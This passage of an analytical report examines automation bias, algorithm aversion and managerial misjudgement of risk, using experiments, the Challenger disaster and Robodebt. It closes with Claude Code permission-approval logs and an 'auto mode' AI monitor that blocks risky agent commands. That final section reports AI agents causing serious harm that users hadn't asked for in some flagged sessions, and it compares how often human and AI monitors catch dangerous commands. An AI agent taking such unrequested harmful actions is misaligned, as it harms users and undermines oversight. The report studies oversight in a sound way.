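The curve peaks at *B* = 1.289/(2 × 1.547), or about 0.42, but three quarters of the participants scored below about 0.31, so most were on the rising part. The 16% figure is for a score of 1, which nobody achieved. At the highest actual score, 0.86, the equation gives about 19%, almost the same as for people with no background. The raw averages also rose and then fell, with a peak nearer 0.2, so the bend is probably real. But few participants knew enough to show what happens at high scores.

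A separate analysis of who used the advice well is more encouraging. Among people who had done badly in practice, accuracy in using the algorithm's advice rose from about 50% to nearly 70% with greater AI background.

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, who receive some teaching about AI. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. In the easier rounds, where people could check the answer themselves, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and civilians in 9.0%.

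After adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, trust in AI and AI background, Kahn and colleagues report much higher rates of 8.3% and 18.2%. Nearly all of the increase comes from a change of denominator. The unadjusted rates of 3.9% and 9.0% are based on all trials with AI advice, including the roughly half where the advice was right and a commission error was impossible. The adjusted rates are based only on trials with wrong advice. Doubling the unadjusted rates to account for this gives 7.8% and 18.0%, close to the adjusted rates.

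Civilians were clearly more likely than cadets to follow wrong advice, but it is hard to say why. The civilians were surveyed in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. Kahn and colleagues argue that the timing doesn't matter because recognising aircraft requires no knowledge of technology, but this doesn't rule out a difference in trust. Civilians who agreed that AI is on balance more accurate than humans outnumbered those who disagreed by 27 percentage points, while among cadets disagreement led by 7 points. The cadets' doubts might come from military training or from three years of watching chatbots make mistakes.

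The cadets were also better at the task, getting 77% of practice rounds right against 52% for the civilians. Civilians who were guessing had more reason to defer to the AI, but they also had fewer right answers to abandon. If first answers in the main rounds were as accurate as in practice, civilians abandoned roughly 35% of the right answers that the AI contradicted, and cadets about 11%. In the adjusted analysis, neither practice scores nor AI background predicted who would follow wrong advice, though five practice questions are a crude test of skill. The result for AI background also makes it less likely that the cadets followed wrong advice less often because they knew more about AI.

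Cadets did respond to how the researchers described the adviser, switching almost twice as often when it was described as "extensively" tested as when it was described as still in training. The description hardly affected the civilians. It was unrelated to the adviser's accuracy, because the researchers had chosen at random whether the advice would be right. Kahn and colleagues take the cadets' response as a sign of well-calibrated trust, which it would be if the description were true. A hospital manager who responds to a vendor's claim of extensive testing is likewise relying on the vendor to describe the system accurately.

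### The 45% who seemed to reject good advice

Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of trials and civilians in 45.1%. They conclude that algorithm aversion was far more common than automation bias in both groups, but the obvious interpretation of these percentages can't be right.

Only about half of the advice was right, and someone guessing at random would already have had the right answer in half of those cases. Right advice could therefore have contradicted people's first answers in only about a quarter of trials, and in fewer for the cadets, who did much better than chance. The 45% rejection rate must include people who kept a right answer that the AI had confirmed. Kahn and colleagues counted people as following advice only if they switched answers, which would produce this result.

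So we can learn almost nothing about aversion from the 45% figure, and the similarity between the groups isn't informative either. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that people may keep an answer because they are confident in it, without distrusting the AI. To distinguish confidence from distrust, researchers would at least need to count only the cases where right advice contradicted a wrong answer.

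In the larger survey, the researchers randomised whether the advice was right, so it contradicted people's first answers about half the time, however skilled they were. People switched answers in 23% of the rounds with advice, including advice from human analysts. Even if every switch followed a disagreement, they kept their own answer in at least about 54% of disagreements. They switched most often for a well-tested human but preferred an AI to a human when both were still in training, so they didn't show a general dislike of machines.

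### Errors that people can and can't check

In another large trial, *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) showed 2,784 online workers in the United States ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted, and participants had to mark it as correct or incorrect. The researchers had written these suggestions themselves, and they scored participants on the last seven, four of which were wrong.

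Participants judged about two thirds of these correctly. That isn't much better than the 57% they would have scored by rejecting everything. How well they did depended heavily on the kind of error:

| Error in the AI's suggestion | Share of people who caught it |
|---|---|
| Misspelt or invented figure | 82% |
| Figure from the wrong year or category | about 77% |
| Figure that breaks the reporting rules | 31% |

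People can catch the first two kinds by comparing the suggestion with the table. Catching the third requires understanding the rules, even though they were printed on every screen. Similarly, only 21% of people correctly judged a suggestion that was right but depended on a technical distinction about purchased electricity.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites this trial as evidence of automation bias. But Beck and colleagues had no group that worked without AI suggestions, so the trial can't show how much of the problem the AI caused. People who didn't understand the reporting rules might have picked the same wrong figures on their own.

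In the trial, half of the participants had to supply the right figure whenever they marked a suggestion as wrong. They marked fewer suggestions as wrong than the other participants did, so they missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, but the difference disappeared in a fuller analysis. Requiring nurses to justify every override on a form could similarly discourage both good and bad overrides.

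People treated the later suggestions the same way whether the first three were all right or all wrong. This fits Jones and colleagues' finding that an AI's record hardly affects people who don't learn the right answers.

People with a less favourable view of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct suggestions. Beck and colleagues call attitude the strongest predictor of performance. But more than half of the scored suggestions were wrong, so any tendency to reject them was likely to improve accuracy. If the AI were right 95% of the time, the same scepticism could easily cause more errors than it prevented.

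Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology professionals, most with over 15 years' experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, the same people saw the images again with estimates from a working AI model. The researchers counted an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum for a type of DNA test.

In 67 of the 560 assisted estimates, a participant crossed the 25% line to agree with the AI. The change was for the worse in 38 cases and for the better in 29. The changes for the worse make up 6.8% of all assisted estimates, within the range that Goddard's review found in other fields of medicine. Yet the AI made the estimates more accurate on average. Without a time limit, the typical error fell from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7, and with a ten-second limit it fell from 15.3 to 12.2.

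Both results can be true because people tended to move about halfway towards the AI's figure. Suppose a pathologist puts one sample at 20% and another at 60%, the AI's figures are 36% and 40%, and the true values are 22% and 45%. Moving halfway gives 28% and 50%. The average error drops from 8.5 points to 5.5, but the estimate for the first sample is now on the wrong side of the cutoff. Moving halfway is reasonable if the adviser is about as accurate as the person and makes different mistakes. People usually move only about 30% of the way towards advice, so these experts showed little sign of algorithm aversion.

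The AI probably didn't cause all 38 harmful changes. Pathologists often disagree about tumour cell percentages, and some of their answers would have changed on a second look two weeks later even without it. A group that repeated the task without AI would have shown how often this happens.

The time limit didn't make harmful changes more common (19 of 280 estimates in each condition), but the resulting errors were larger, averaging 27.8 points instead of 19.4. More experienced participants relied on the AI less. Other things being equal, those with over 15 years' experience closed about 18 percentage points less of the gap between their initial estimate and the AI's than those with under five years.

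### Accurate advice that discriminates

The tasks in all of these experiments had a right answer. Reviewers of AI sometimes have to reject advice for reasons other than error, such as unfairness. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested this for the European Commission with 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany.

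Each professional chose 12 times between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums or decided how much of a loan to repay, and the professionals earned more if they chose people who had done well. About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third got advice from a "generic" AI that used gender and nationality, strongly favouring men and slightly favouring Germans. The rest got advice from a "fair" AI that ignored both. The researchers told people which AI they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

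Despite the warning, people were just as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one, and their oversight did not prevent the generic AI's discrimination. The fair AI reduced gender bias but not nationality bias, because people overrode its fairer advice to follow their own preferences. Germans tended to prefer Germans, and Italians tended to prefer Italians.

Not all of this is automation bias, because participants had noticed the AI's advice and had reasons to take it. The generic AI was the more accurate of the two, at about 92% against 85% in the researchers' own tests, and participants were paid for picking good performers, so following it was in their interest. In later interviews, they said they would put their company's interests above their own view of fairness if the two conflicted. An official who signs off on such a system may likewise know that it discriminates and approve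 it because it performs well.

The Commission's summaries of this study can both be true, although they sound contradictory. EU Policy Lab (2024) wrote that the overseers largely ignored the AI's advice, while EU Policy Lab (2025) stressed that they were just as likely to follow a biased AI as a fair one. The second statement only compares the two systems, so it would hold even if the overseers seldom followed either.

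Participants followed AI advice much more often in an experiment at the University of Washington. They picked three of five job candidates, first alone and then with simulated AI advice that was neutral, moderately biased or severely biased by race. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports that people's choices came to resemble the AI's. The four qualified candidates had equal credentials, so the advice was one of the few things that set them apart. In the Commission's study, applicants also differed in education, income and interview scores, so people had other reasons to choose between them. An AI's bias may have the most influence on close decisions, where a reviewer also has the least reason to object.

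### Crowdworkers and professionals

Many experiments on automation bias recruit online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly and lose nothing if an answer is wrong. Ziadeh and Knoche suspect this accounts for much of the bias these experiments find. Of the studies in their review that looked for automation bias, nine found it and four didn't. Five of those that found it used workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, on tasks such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Two tested people with relevant training, such as medical students, on tasks unlike their real work. Three tested domain professionals on their own tasks and found much weaker effects. (These groups add up to ten, so one study seems to be counted twice.) The four studies that found no bias all tested professionals on their own kind of work.

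A tally of 13 studies can't show whether that pattern is due to the people or the tasks. In most of the studies that found automation bias, participants made predictions about the future, which are harder to check than a scan or a document. Studies of professionals also tend to be small, so they can easily miss an effect of a few percent.

Putting the experiments side by side doesn't show a clear advantage for professionals:

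| Participants | Task | Wrong advice accepted, as a share of all AI-advised answers | As a share of wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilians (Kahn and colleagues) | Identifying aircraft | 9.0% | about 18% |
| Cadets (Kahn and colleagues) | Identifying aircraft | 3.9% | about 8% |
| Pathology professionals (Rosbach and colleagues) | Estimating tumour cells | 6.8% | not reported |
| Online workers (Beck and colleagues) | Checking emissions figures | not reported | 18% to 69%, depending on the error |

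Although the pathologists were doing their own job, their results fell between those of the cadets and the civilians. The online workers appear to have done worst, but they saw the AI's answer first and had to apply unfamiliar rules.

The online workers also don't seem to have been careless. They spent about 50 seconds on each table and caught most of the errors they could check by looking, whereas people clicking at random would have missed every kind of error equally often. Half of them were offered a £0.75 bonus for being in the most accurate tenth, and the offer made no difference. This isn't a strong test of whether stakes matter, though, since the bonus was worth 7.5 pence on average, on top of a payment of £1.95.

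The best evidence that trained people with serious responsibilities are also susceptible to bad advice comes from medicine. Besides the 6% to 11% in Goddard's review, Rosbach and colleagues cite a pooled estimate that wrong advice from a clinical decision aid makes a wrong judgment 26% more likely. If doctors working alone would be wrong in 20 of 100 cases, they would be wrong in about 25 after bad advice. An earlier study by Stephan Dreiseitl and Michael Binder found that less experienced physicians were more likely to change a diagnosis when a decision aid disagreed with them.

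Doctors may be prone to omission errors too, which the newer experiments above did not measure. In the aircraft experiments, for example, people who got no advice in a round had no chance to change their answer. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested clinicians with an AI that withheld some of its predictions. This reduced the harm from automation bias overall, but clinicians missed more conditions that patients had (false negatives). They may have taken a missing prediction as a sign that the patient was healthy.

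Ziadeh and Knoche are probably right that studies of online workers exaggerate the problem among professionals. But a lack of motivation doesn't easily explain the medical results. Expertise seems to help mainly by giving people something to check the advice against, and it helps less when the case is difficult or time is short.

### Which error is more common

The answer depends on how accurate the AI is compared with the person. If *h* and *a* are again the person's and the AI's chances of being right, with independent errors, the AI will contradict a right answer with probability *h*(1 − *a*) and a wrong one with probability (1 − *h*)*a*. For a nurse who is right about 90% of 1,000 patients, this gives:

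| Model's accuracy | Right answers the model contradicts | Wrong answers the model could correct |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, as in the aircraft experiments | 450 | 50 |
| 95% | 45 | 95 |

Suppose the nurse keeps her own answer in 54% of disagreements, the minimum for participants in the nine-country survey. With the 50% model, she would accept wrong advice 207 times and reject right advice 27 times. With the 95% model, she would accept wrong advice about 21 times and reject right advice about 51 times. Although she behaves the same way with both models, automation bias looks like the main problem with the first and algorithm aversion with the second. Experiments in which half of the advice is wrong therefore can't show which error will be more common with a good model.

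However, people make more automation bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varies, according to a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera that Kahn and colleagues cite. With the 95% model, commission errors would outnumber rejections of correct advice if the nurse gave way in more than about 68% of disagreements. The people in the aircraft surveys were well below that level, but Jones and colleagues' participants, who talked to a persuasive chatbot about questions they found hard, were often above it.

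Experienced professionals who form their own view first, on a task they can check, are therefore more likely to reject good advice. Commission errors, in which people accept bad advice, should be the main kind of error among people who can't check the answer, see the AI's answer first, or read a long argument for it.

A low error rate can also hide how little a person checks the model's advice. If the nurse accepted the 95%-accurate model's answer in 90% of disagreements, she would make about 55 errors per 1,000 patients, compared with 100 on her own. But she would catch only four or five of the 45 model mistakes she could have caught.

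## Managers' and officials' estimates of failure

In most of the experiments described so far, people judged one AI answer at a time. Managers and officials usually have to approve a whole system, and few studies have directly tested how well they estimate its chance of failing. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026), a theoretical paper, says one obstacle is that the results of executive decisions take a long time to appear. It suggests checking the assumptions and the quality of the evidence in the meantime, though a manager could pass that check and still be wrong about the probability of failure.

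The best-documented comparison of managers with engineers comes from a different technology.

### The space shuttle

In January 1986 NASA's space shuttle Challenger broke apart just over a minute after launch, killing its crew of seven. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official accident report, the physicist Richard Feynman found that working engineers at NASA put the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew on any one flight at roughly 1 in 100, while management put it at 1 in 100,000. If management had been right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for almost 300 years and expected to lose only one.

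NASA flew 135 missions before retiring the shuttle in 2011, and lost two of them, Challenger and, in 2003, Columbia.

| Estimated risk per flight | Expected losses in 135 flights | Chance of two or more losses | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (engineers) | 1.35 | 39% | 0.0146 |
| 1 in 100,000 (management) | 0.00135 | about one in a million | 0.0148 |

The engineers' figure fits the record well, while management's is almost impossible to reconcile with it. The two figures still have nearly the same Brier scores because losses were so rare. Anyone scoring managers' estimates of rare AI failures should also compare the number of failures the managers expected with the number that happened.

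All 24 shuttle missions before Challenger's last flight had returned safely, but that record could hardly have settled the argument over the risk of failure. Even if the risk was 1 in 100 per flight, there was a 79% chance that all 24 would return safely.

The base rate for rockets was a better guide. NASA's range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was more reasonable for mature designs, and that special care might bring it below 1 in 100 but probably not to 1 in 1,000. The shuttle had two solid rocket boosters, which doubled the risk. NASA officials rejected the comparison, arguing that because the shuttle carried people, its chance of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be. A hospital manager reading that a triage model has "99% sensitivity"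 might similarly need to ask the vendor whether the model achieves that figure or is supposed to.

The engineers also disagreed with each other, by a factor of 100 or more, about the chance that the main engines would fail. Those at NASA's Marshall centre estimated 1 in 300, and an independent engineer thought 1 or 2 in 100 was reasonable. The lowest of the engineers' estimates, 1 in 10,000, came from Rocketdyne, which built the engines. Management again said 1 in 100,000. Neither accident started in the main engines, so the flight record can't show which of these estimates was best.

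### How the managers could have been so wrong

Part of the explanation is that NASA got used to seeing damage. On earlier flights, hot gas had eroded the O-rings, the rubber seals in the booster joints. The design allowed for no erosion, but officials took each safe return as evidence that the damage was acceptable. The erosion had reached only a third of the depth at which a ring had failed in a test, and they called this a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that a safety factor is meant to cover unexpected loads on a part that is working properly, and the erosion showed that the seals were not working properly.

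Standards for the engines' turbine blades slipped in a similar way. The original rule required sample engines to run without failure for twice the time NASA wanted to certify. NASA later certified blades for up to 1,375 seconds at full power, a running time at which inspectors had already found cracks in one set. Eventually it was possible to claim that no engine had failed, because only a complete fracture counted as a failure.

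The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). People in an organisation come to treat a departure from the design as normal because nothing terrible follows. In Vaughan's account, both engineers and managers took part, mostly by following the rules. A hospital could easily do the same, for example by setting a limit of 2% under-triage, finding 3% in the first audit with no deaths, and making 3% the new limit.

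Warnings may also fail to reach the person who decides. The night before the Challenger launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's boosters, argued against flying in such cold weather. Their managers overruled them, and the most senior NASA officials who approved the launch didn't know about the objection.

Filtering can make a manager overconfident even if they reason perfectly about what they hear. Suppose that 10% of systems like the triage model fail badly, and that staff notice a warning sign in 80% of the systems that will fail and 10% of those that won't. If every warning reaches the manager, hearing nothing lowers the chance of failure to

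(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.9) ≈ 2.4%

Now suppose warnings go through three layers of management and each layer passes on half of those it receives. Only one in eight reaches the manager at the top, so hearing no warnings should lower that manager's estimate of the chance of failure only to 9.2%. A manager who doesn't know about the filtering will still estimate 2.4%.

Schedule pressure is the third common explanation. NASA was flying far fewer missions a year than it had promised, and a delay was certain to be noticed, whereas a small risk might not be. Such pressure can affect managers' decisions and public estimates without changing what they believe. They may approve a launch they think is risky, or give outsiders a lower estimate of the risk than their own. Feynman left open whether managers believed their figures when he wrote that management exaggerated the shuttle's reliability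 "for whatever purpose".

One disaster can't show how often managers are too optimistic, because investigators study projects that failed, not launches that went fine despite engineers' objections. Many of NASA's managers had trained as engineers, so the gap between their estimates and the engineers' probably came more from their position than from a lack of technical knowledge. A hospital manager who approves an AI model is in much the same position, and usually knows less about the technology.

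### Surveys of executives

Several recent surveys asked executives and their staff similar questions about AI. Almost all come from companies that sell software or advice and so have an interest in finding that executives are less prepared than they think.

The security vendor Heimdal (2026) surveyed 1,000 IT professionals in Britain and the United States. Executives were more likely than the mid-level staff who manage AI to say their organisation had AI risk under control. The accounting and consulting firm Grant Thornton found the same kind of gap in technology departments but the reverse in operations. Sinch, which sells business messaging software, asked about rollbacks, in which a company withdraws an AI agent it has deployed.

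| Survey | Answer | Executives or business leaders | Staff or technical leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heimdal, US | AI risk is under control | 29% | 7% |
| Heimdal, UK | AI risk is under control | 18% | 11% |
| Grant Thornton, technology | Extremely prepared for AI's privacy and security challenges | 53% | 31% |
| Grant Thornton, operations | AI strategy is fully implemented | 11% | 26% |
| Sinch | Company has rolled back an AI agent | 69% | 78% |

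The first three rows resemble the NASA case, but nobody checked whether the risk was under control. The executives may know about safeguards that their staff don't, and people can interpret "under control" differently. Heimdal's survey covered only IT workers, so it compares senior with junior people rather than laypeople with specialists.

Some evidence suggests that the staff are better informed. According to Compare the Cloud's *Executives Say AI Risk Is Under Control*, 56% of UK teams in Heimdal's survey with full visibility of how their organisation used AI named data leakage as a top concern, compared with 27% of teams with no visibility. Greater visibility may have made teams more worried, or teams that were already worried may have set up monitoring.

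Sinch's survey comes closest to testing executives' judgment, because it compares their confidence with something that happened. About 90% of leaders said they were confident that their company was ready for AI agents, but their rollback rate was the same as that of the less confident leaders, so confidence did not predict rollbacks. This is weaker evidence of poor judgment than it seems, because a rollback can reflect careful monitoring as well as a bad system, and only a tenth of the leaders were in the less confident group. The nine-point difference between technical and business leaders in the table may be more informative. Sinch describes the two groups as working at the same organisations, so some business leaders probably didn't know about a rollback or didn't count it as one.

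Senior managers are sometimes less optimistic about AI than the people below them. In a survey by the consultancy EY, covered by Euronews (2025), one in five chief executives thought they had AI risk under control, compared with a third of their senior colleagues. Grant Thornton suggests that chief operating officers are less positive than their staff because they are closer to the results that the AI strategy has to produce. That could be right, but a chief operating officer who says a strategy is unfinished may not expect it to fail.

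Executives also report few problems. *The Hidden Risk in AI Adoption* (2026), by the executive search firm Stanton Chase, found that 66% of its panel had never had a significant AI incident, compared with 39% among technology companies. The firm attributes the difference to those companies being further ahead in using AI, and expects other industries to catch up. Technology companies may also be better at noticing incidents. An executive elsewhere who takes a clean record as proof of safety may not have used AI enough to run into problems.

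Workiva, which sells software for company reporting, surveyed more than 2,700 finance, risk, sustainability and legal professionals (Associations Now, 2026). About a quarter said internal audits had found errors that reached the board or people outside the company, though AI didn't necessarily cause them. Only 11% thought their data was good enough for AI. Even so, executives were more likely than practitioners to be "very confident" in AI output that goes into annual reports without human review.

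Boards seem to pay more attention to who is responsible for an AI system than to how it works. When the consultancy Pearl Meyer asked directors and executives which factors matter most in being ready to deploy AI, 45% of board members put clear ownership and decision rights in their top three, compared with 22% of top executives (Fortune, 2026). For data quality, infrastructure and security, the figures were 18% of board members and 49% of other executives. Asking who is in charge is reasonable, but the answer doesn't tell a board how likely a failure is. *Split Decisions* (2026), a survey of 625 chief executives and board members by the consultancy BCG, also found that fewer than 10% of either group thought a chief AI officer should lead AI strategy.

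None of these surveys had respondents estimate the probability of a particular failure, so they can't show whether executives are well calibrated. At most they suggest that executives and staff in the same kind of company often have different information.

### Officials and advice they already agree with

Experiments on public officials have a clearer standard of comparison, but they test decisions about individuals, not decisions about whether to approve a system. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands on automation bias and what they call selective adherence, following advice mainly when it fits a stereotype. Participants assessed teachers with the help of a prediction that contradicted other evidence about those teachers. The researchers told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert.

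The 605 people in the first study were no more likely to follow the algorithm's advice than the expert's. The same was true of the 904 people in the second study, but they followed a prediction more often when it forecast poor performance by a teacher from a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. The third study tested 1,345 civil servants and found neither automation bias (following the algorithm more than the expert) nor selective adherence (following advice more often when it matches a stereotype).

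Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the timing explains the result for civil servants. The study took place soon after a scandal in which the Dutch tax authority, relying partly on a discriminatory algorithm, had wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. The scandal may have made civil servants unusually alert to discrimination. If so, the alertness might not last, and the result is weak evidence about officials in countries without such a scandal. Also, because the study compares reliance on an algorithm with reliance on a human expert, people who rely too much on both show no automation bias by this measure, even though they still accept bad advice.

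In *'Just like I thought'*, a 2023 study, researchers gave Dutch police officers a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system. The officers trusted and followed recommendations that matched their own professional judgment, and explanations made no difference to their trust.

This protects well against errors that an officer would recognise, but not against errors that the officer and the system share. A model that underestimates pain in some patients won't surprise a nurse who tends to do the same. The problem could be worse when someone approves a whole system. An official who already believes many people cheat on their benefits has little reason to doubt a system that finds a lot of cheating.

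### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019, under a scheme known as Robodebt, the Australian government wrongly demanded money from people who had received welfare payments. The scheme used an automated calculation, not AI in the modern sense. The Department of Human Services divided a person's annual income from tax records by 26 and compared the result with the income the person had reported each fortnight. If the reported income was lower, the department asked the person to prove that the report was right, and demanded repayment if they couldn't.

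Suppose someone earns 2,000 Australian dollars a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and correctly reports no income while on benefits. The system averages their annual income of 26,000 dollars to 1,000 dollars a fortnight, so it wrongly calculates that they failed to declare 13,000 dollars while on benefits.

Canberra Daily's *Revealed* (2026) reports that the scheme recovered more than 750 million dollars from almost 400,000 people and was linked to several suicides. The government stopped raising debts from averaged income alone after its Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that aspects of the averaging broke social security law.

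Officials had heard warnings from the start. *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023) describes an assistant director at Human Services who objected in 2014 that nobody had tested the proposal with policy staff, lawyers or outside groups. A director shared these reservations but felt there was no time to stop. Lawyers at another department, Social Services, advised that same year that averaging might not be lawful. In February 2015 the minister for social services, Scott Morrison, received a document that described the averaging and the need for new legislation. But the version that went to a cabinet committee in March didn't mention averaging and said no new law was necessary, and the committee approved it.

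Two inquiries disagreed about how this happened. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) concluded that Morrison had allowed cabinet to be misled because he did not ask why the legal position had reversed. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that a general manager at Human Services had deliberately misled officials at Social Services by telling them that the scheme would not use averaging, and it cleared Morrison of corrupt conduct.

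Its reasons describe how ministers approve proposals in practice. The proposal was one of 51 from Morrison's portfolio. The committee met for four to six hours at a time over several weeks and worked mainly from the finance department's summaries, usually paying little attention to the attached documents. Morrison wasn't a lawyer, and the heads of both departments had vouched for the proposal. Departments also often disagreed about a proposal at first and resolved it later, so an objection that had disappeared was only a weak sign of a problem.

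The National Anti-Corruption Commission also considered what would have happened if Morrison had asked the question. By then the Social Services officials who had first objected knew that the scheme used averaging, but had come to believe it was legal. He would probably have been told that the department now understood the scheme better. This is a serious problem for any sign-off, because a signer who questions the people who prepared the proposal will often hear the same mistake again.

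Anybody might have found the flaw by asking what the scheme would do to someone who worked for only half the year. Federal judge Bernard Murphy wrote in 2021 that it should have been obvious to the senior officials and ministers responsible that many welfare recipients don't have a steady income. The flaw is easier to see in hindsight, but working through the half-year example takes no technical knowledge. A hospital manager would find it harder to spot a triage model's weaknesses this way, because the model doesn't follow a rule that fits in one sentence.

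### Misjudged risk, ignored information or incentive

Some of the people behind Robodebt honestly misjudged it. Compliance staff had long used income averaging as a last resort when they could find no other evidence of what someone earned. Two of the officials who developed the scheme believed that automating the averaging was no different in principle, and both inquiries accepted that this belief was sincere. The National Anti-Corruption Commission blames their branch's "profound ignorance" of social security law and its failure to involve the department's lawyers properly.

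The remedy for misjudgment is competent advice from someone outside the project. The Royal Commission thinks an independent legal opinion would very likely have stopped the scheme, or at least delayed it until parliament changed the law. It recommended attaching all such advice to budget proposals, and the government has adopted this recommendation. But ministers who work from summaries may not read an attachment. The commission also recommended that the proposal itself state whether it needs new legislation, which may do more good.

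In other cases the information existed and people didn't pass it on. Lawyers Weekly reports that government lawyers left advice in draft and didn't make sure that senior officials saw it. During an Ombudsman's investigation in 2017, a deputy secretary at Social Services withheld the 2014 legal advice and gave misleading explanations, as the National Anti-Corruption Commission later found. The Ombudsman concluded that the scheme complied with the law. To stop advice from being left in draft, the Royal Commission recommends that officials at Social Services either finalise a draft within three months or record why they haven't. It also recommends that managers consult frontline staff when designing a programme and respond to their feedback.

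But better reporting isn't always enough. After public criticism, Human Services hired the consultancy PwC in 2017 to find out what had gone wrong. The department later told PwC not to deliver its final report, most likely for fear of a leak. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, the department did not hide the facts from the minister, who received them in a presentation. The scheme ran for two more years. This shows that a minister can learn about serious failures and still keep a system running, though not that anyone knowingly continued an illegal scheme, because by then the minister also had the Ombudsman's mistaken assurance that it was lawful.

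Incentives help explain why so few people looked more closely. The Australian Public Service Commission describes the officials it investigated as highly experienced, but says many focused solely on saving money by reducing welfare fraud. The New Daily (2024) reports that employees felt unable to raise risks because senior leaders were intimidating, and that criticism came across as delaying government policy. The National Anti-Corruption Commission also found a rushed timetable and unreasonable pressure on staff to deliver.

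Incentives were arguably the deepest of the three faults, since pressure to deliver savings gave people a reason not to ask lawyers or pass on their advice. Training officials to estimate probabilities would have done little about this, because someone who expects to be punished for saying "30%" will say "low" however well calibrated they are. The Royal Commission recommended that the government consider giving a body the power to audit automated decisions, and that agencies publish the rules and algorithms for independent experts to examine. Both would help because outsiders' careers don't depend on the project's success.

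To find out why its managers' estimates differ from its engineers', an organisation could privately ask both groups for the chance of a specific failure before a system goes live, then give them the same documents and ask again. If the managers' estimates move towards the engineers', the managers were missing information. If the managers' private estimates are much higher than the figure on the approval form, the incentives are wrong. If managers still privately expect almost no failures after reading the documents, only the outcomes can show whether they or the engineers have misjudged the risk. Nobody appears to have asked NASA's managers in this way, so it is impossible to say whether they believed their figure of 1 in 100,000.

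## Approval and override records from systems in use

Many organisations log what an automated system recommended and what the person in charge did in response. These logs cover real decisions, where a wrong approval can wipe a company's data or leave a child in danger. They can also run for years, while the laboratory experiments on automation bias gave each person a few dozen decisions at most.

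Logs usually don't record whether each request should have been approved, so an approval rate alone can't show whether people are checking. Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 requests, of which 990 are sound. A perfect reviewer approves 99% of the requests, and a reviewer who approves everything unread approves 100%. A reviewer who approves all ten bad requests but rejects ten sound ones also has a rate of 99%.

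### Permission requests from a coding agent

Anthropic's Claude Code is an AI agent that writes and runs software. In its manual mode, it asks the user for permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that users accepted 93% of these requests, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports 97%. Anthropic doesn't give the number of requests behind either figure. Users may have become less careful between the two reports, but the agent may also have made fewer bad requests, or the more careful users may have moved to other settings.

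Anthropic thinks an approval rate of 97% suggests that many users approve requests by reflex, though it accepts that most requests are probably safe. Users reject 39% of the plans that the agent proposes before starting work. This contrast is some evidence of reflexive approval, but a plan gives people more to disagree with than a single command does, and a rejection may only mean that the user wanted something different.

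The approval rate also excludes actions that users let the agent take without asking. By June 2026, about 48% of active users of the command-line version had rules that in effect let the agent run any command without asking. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission requests switched off.

To find out how well people check, Anthropic had a research vendor plant a bad request. The vendor gave 1,053 paid professional testers a coding task and, partway through, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Anthropic also ran the same commands through "auto mode", in which a separate AI model reviews the agent's actions and blocks risky ones. Its published totals imply the following breakdown:

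| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and auto mode caught 89%. Of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode missed, the testers caught only six, or about 5%, so human review would have added little as a second check. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% of those after 50 or more requests. Fatigue could explain this drop, but so could the fact that people who click quickly get through more requests and therefore account for more of the late ones.

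The result probably exaggerates how careless people are with their own work. The testers worked in a practice environment, so they had less to lose than a developer whose files are at risk. Anthropic was also arguing for auto mode, which it made the default for many users that month. In its March account, it described auto mode as arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully checks every action.

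Still, the experiment helps interpret the log. Users reject 3% of requests. If all of those were dangerous, and users caught dangerous requests as rarely as the testers did, 22% of all requests would be dangerous, which is hard to believe. Either users are much more alert in their own projects, or most of their rejections are unrelated to danger.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had already flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. These percentages therefore don't measure the rate of harm in ordinary use. People may also keep manual approval for their riskier work, which would widen the gap.

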